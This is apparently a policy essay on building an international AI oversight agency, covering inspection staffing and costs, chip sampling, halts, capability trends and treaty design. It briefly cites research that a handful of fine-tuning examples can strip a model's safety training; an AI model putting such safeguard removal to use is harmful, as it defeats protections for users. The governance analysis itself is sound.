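*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes a commission to establish a scientific position on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, but expects it to struggle with political pressure and a shortage of research. Legal powers would solve neither problem. The IPCC's secretariat began with about four people, so a small office is enough if scientists volunteer and governments that distrust each other take part. Those governments need to take part because a report by American and British scientists alone would probably persuade few Chinese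 officials.

Testing can also start small, because two institutes that test the same model can learn from their differences. But people may treat a good result as a certificate. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that as few as ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, can undermine a model's safety training. Even a larger agency's tests would therefore reveal little about altered copies of a model that anyone can download.

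Every incident report is useful by itself, since it can warn other developers. But to compare companies, the agency would need them to be legally required to report, and it would need some way to check their reports. Suppose company A has 20 incidents and reports 18, while company B has 60 and reports 6. The agency could warn everyone about the 24 incidents it knew of, but A would look three times as dangerous as B, although it had a third as many incidents.

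That duty could make companies less candid. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots since 1976, and it can do this partly because it isn't the regulator that punishes them. An AI agency that started with incident reports and later gained inspectors might have to keep the inspectors separate from the office that collects the reports.

### What inspection would take

Here is an illustration with assumed numbers. An agency covers 200 sites and sends four inspectors to each of them four times a year, for five days at a time:

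200 sites × 4 visits × 4 inspectors × 5 days = 16,000 inspector-days a year.

If each inspector spends 120 days a year in the field, the agency needs about 133 inspectors. They spend the rest of the year on travel, training, reports and leave.

Some costs hardly shrink when there are fewer sites. The agency needs people to keep a register of chips, analyse records, protect trade secrets and handle legal disputes whether it visits 20 sites or 200. Suppose this takes 100 staff and $10 million a year for secure computers and equipment, and that each employee costs $200,000, including travel. (The IAEA's regular budget comes to about $164,000 per member of staff.)

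| Sites | Inspectors | All staff | Yearly cost | Cost per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133 | 233 | $57 million | $0.28 million |
| 100 | 67 | 167 | $43 million | $0.43 million |
| 50 | 33 | 133 | $37 million | $0.73 million |
| 20 | 13 | 113 | $33 million | $1.63 million |

Cutting the number of sites by 90 percent reduces the cost by only 42 percent, which is a real argument for inspecting many sites. But even the largest version costs less than the OPCW, so cost is a poor reason to delay inspections.

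Published figures suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, compared with 800 in the illustration. A yearly stocktake at a large nuclear plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks, or 70 to 140 inspector-days, while the illustration allows 80 inspector-days per site. The paper roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than those of nuclear inspections or of the same order of magnitude.

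The number of sites is less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Many of these do little AI work, but companies have built more since. Visiting all of them at the same rate would take 223 to 883 inspectors. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, which would take at least 6,700 inspectors. An agency is unlikely to get that many, so it would have to concentrate on the largest clusters, or governments would have to make owners move their chips into fewer buildings, as Scher and colleagues propose.

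Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If *M* of the world's *N* declared chips are missing or altered, and inspectors check *n* at random, they have roughly this chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If cheating requires 10,000 of them, checking about 4,650 chips a year gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one used for cheating. In the illustration, that means checking fewer than six chips per visit.

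Random checks work only if the inspectors choose the sites. If there is cheating at one of 200 sites, an agency that draws 20 by lot each year has a 10 percent chance of visiting that site in any given year. If governments pick the 20, the chance may be zero, yet the clean reports will still reassure people. A small inspectorate therefore needs the right to choose its sites more than it needs extra staff. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, allowed each side only 18 inspections a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests the treaty's short, highly structured inspections as a precedent for data centres.

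Hidden sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The agency would also need tips. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* found that the IAEA learned about the facilities in three of them mainly from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the IAEA had exceptional powers.

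Whistleblowers could also help, and they need no new technology. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

Even full powers do not guarantee that inspectors can enter a site. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025.

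### Ordering a halt

A halt would take few staff but a great deal of authority. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a whole monitored data centre as a reliable last resort, so the order may be easy to carry out. But the agency would first need the right to give it, which the IAEA lacks, and the developer's own government would have to be willing to enforce it.

Membership matters even more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might take a couple of years to catch up. Six months could be very useful for fixing a dangerous flaw in a model, but of little use for the halt that Scher and colleagues want, which could last for decades.

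A partial halt can also give false assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations, the legal limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 28 hours. Governments that stopped training because all declared sites were idle could be badly mistaken about whether others had stopped too.

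The case for starting at full strength is therefore much better for a long halt than for a scientific panel. But a smaller power could still be useful. For example, an agency might be able to delay a single training run for 30 days while institutes tested an earlier version of the model. The agency would need the host government's consent and one company's cooperation, rather than a worldwide system for finding chips.

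### Two kinds of laboratory

Ho and colleagues propose a joint project to research AI safety, with its own computing power and access to advanced models. They worry that companies would not give it enough access, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Solving these problems does not require a huge laboratory. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips.

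Those innovations made models more capable rather than safer, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only in large experiments. Still, a laboratory with 1,000 H100s could probably do valuable work. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, and employing 60 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year.

Of the six tasks, building general AI before anyone else, as a project like MacAskill's would, most clearly needs both money and power on the first day. A hundred thousand H100s would cost more than $3 billion, not counting buildings or electricity, and the leading companies keep expanding, so a project a tenth of the necessary size would fall behind. The project would also need its members to stop competing projects on their own territory.

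### AI's pace and the pace of institutions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. The table compares this pace with that of four earlier institutions.

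| Institution | From signature to operation | Doublings in that time | When it gained strong powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 9 months | 2.5 | About 13 years later, with full inspections under a second treaty |
| European Coal and Steel Community | 16 months | 4.4 | At its opening |
| OPCW | 4 years and 5 months | 15 | At its opening |
| CTBTO | 30 years, and it still cannot inspect | About 100 | Not yet |

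Over 16 months, AI would go from doing one-hour tasks to doing 22-hour tasks, so a treaty's list of dangerous abilities could be out of date before even a fast-moving agency opened.

But we can't tell from the comparison when AI will become dangerous, because a long software task is not necessarily harmful. We also don't know whether the trend will last. Fifteen doublings would turn one hour into more than 13 years of full-time work, which is a good reason not to extend the trend that far.

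People also disagree about the measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that the task lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the projected dates by only about four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger discrepancy, which was growing. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Founders may therefore have more time than the trend implies, though probably not enough to be comfortable with a delay like the IAEA's.

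Rapid AI progress does not settle which route governments should take. The IAEA reached full inspections about 17 years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. The OPCW had strong powers from the day it opened, but that was also about 17 years after its first working group. The gradual route was no slower in these cases, and it let the IAEA train inspectors along the way. Two cases prove little, though, and the coal and steel community, which also began with strong powers, needed only 27 months.

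### Unfinished tools

Whatever powers governments agree on, an AI agency could not have all the equipment it needs on its first day. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how companies use large numbers of chips:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
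- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but the three technical ones will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Physical inspection is ready now, though it takes a lot of labour. Software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers could follow soon and might cost less than $1 million over several years. Meters that count a chip's operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches all need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

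If work started in earnest in 2027, chip meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari worries that this could be too late. A few companies now make nearly all the best chips, so a few governments could require the meters. That leverage may fade between about 2032 and 2036, as other countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to spread training over many places.

Ansari advises governments to fund the research before they pass laws that depend on it. This is a good argument for waiting until the devices exist before hiring hundreds of people to operate them. It is also an argument for spending money early on prototypes, trial inspections and teams that try to defeat them. Meanwhile, a treaty could give the agency the right to use such devices once they pass agreed tests.

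### Aiming at the wrong thing

An agency that starts large may also start with the wrong rules. Most proposals regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, and the European Union's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. Ansari cites one proposal to raise that threshold tenfold and other research that found serious risks in models far below it. Developers can also train a large model, keep it private, and use it to train a smaller one that falls under the limit. Gomes adds that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power, so a threshold based on training computation doesn't cover it.

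A mistake like this is easier to correct in an office of 20 people than in an inspectorate whose 133 inspectors have all trained to count chips. But a small agency would have just as much trouble correcting it if its charter fixed the threshold, while a large agency could correct it if its council had the power to change the threshold.

### Asking for too much

The most serious objection is that governments may refuse a strong agency and end up with no agency at all. Hatz, reviewing the nuclear comparison, notes that there is no agreement on the risks of AI like the agreement on nuclear risks that followed Hiroshima.

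Suppose governments have a 60 percent chance of agreeing on a modest treaty and a 10 percent chance of agreeing on a strong one. If they can try only once, the strong treaty is the better aim only if it would do more than six times as much good. That seems unlikely for incident reporting but more plausible for a halt, because a halt without China might last only six months.

Attempting the strong treaty is less risky if negotiators can fall back on the modest one, as governments fell back on the GATT when the ITO failed. If half of the failed attempts at a strong treaty still produced the modest one, the strong treaty would need to do only one and a half times as much good to justify the attempt. Negotiators who want a strong treaty should therefore draft the modest one at the same time, so that it can take effect on its own. This works less well if the failed attempt takes several years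 or leaves the main powers angrier than before.

### Writing growth into the charter

Governments can also agree at the start on how a modest agency will become stronger, for example by giving it powers that take effect only when triggered. Inspectors might gain the right to enter any site in a country after they find an undeclared cluster of more than 10,000 chips there. Such a power would cost little until then, and governments would not have to negotiate it during a crisis.

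Dormant powers have a mixed record. As Scher notes, no country has yet demanded a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, and ministers refused the coal and steel community's production quotas in 1959 but allowed them in 1980. If using a dormant power requires every country's consent, the country under suspicion can block its use.

An automatic trigger avoids the veto but may go off by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of sites each year, an agency with 200 sites will have two false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each leads to an extra inspection, but less so if each leads to a halt. An automatic halt could lapse after 14 days unless a majority voted to extend it. Some governments would still object, because a country that expects to be the target may dislike a dormant power almost as much as an active one.

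An agency also needs income that grows with its work. In the illustration, a yearly fee of about $283,000 per site would cover the budget for 200 sites. That fee is less than 0.1 percent of what 10,000 H100s cost in 2025. If the number of sites tripled, the same fee would raise $170 million, but the agency would need only about $110 million, so the fee could fall without reducing the share of sites that inspectors visited. Founders could also put two years' budget into a reserve. If a member that paid a quarter of the costs stopped paying, the reserve would cover the gap for eight years.

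A review date is useful mainly if the treaty also specifies what happens when the review ends in deadlock. Suppose inspections begin at the 20 largest sites and extend to all 200 in the third year unless two thirds of the members vote to stop the expansion. In a body of 30 members, any 11 could keep the expansion on schedule, whereas the same number could block it under an ordinary amendment rule that required two thirds to approve it.

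Finally, governments can tighten rules without new ratifications, as they do with limits on listed chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would require only a small number of governments to agree to changes in their proposed agreement. A treaty could also lower its computing threshold each year to a third of the previous year's level, to keep up with more efficient training.

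Automatic tightening would quickly create a great deal of work. The threshold would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. If training runs took as long as before, a 0.1-megawatt site could then do what had once required 10 megawatts. On the 2023 estimates, the number of data centres large enough to matter would rise from at most 1,325 to at least 10,000. The agency would therefore also need automatic funding and a duty to move chips into fewer buildings, or it would soon be unable to check compliance with its rules.
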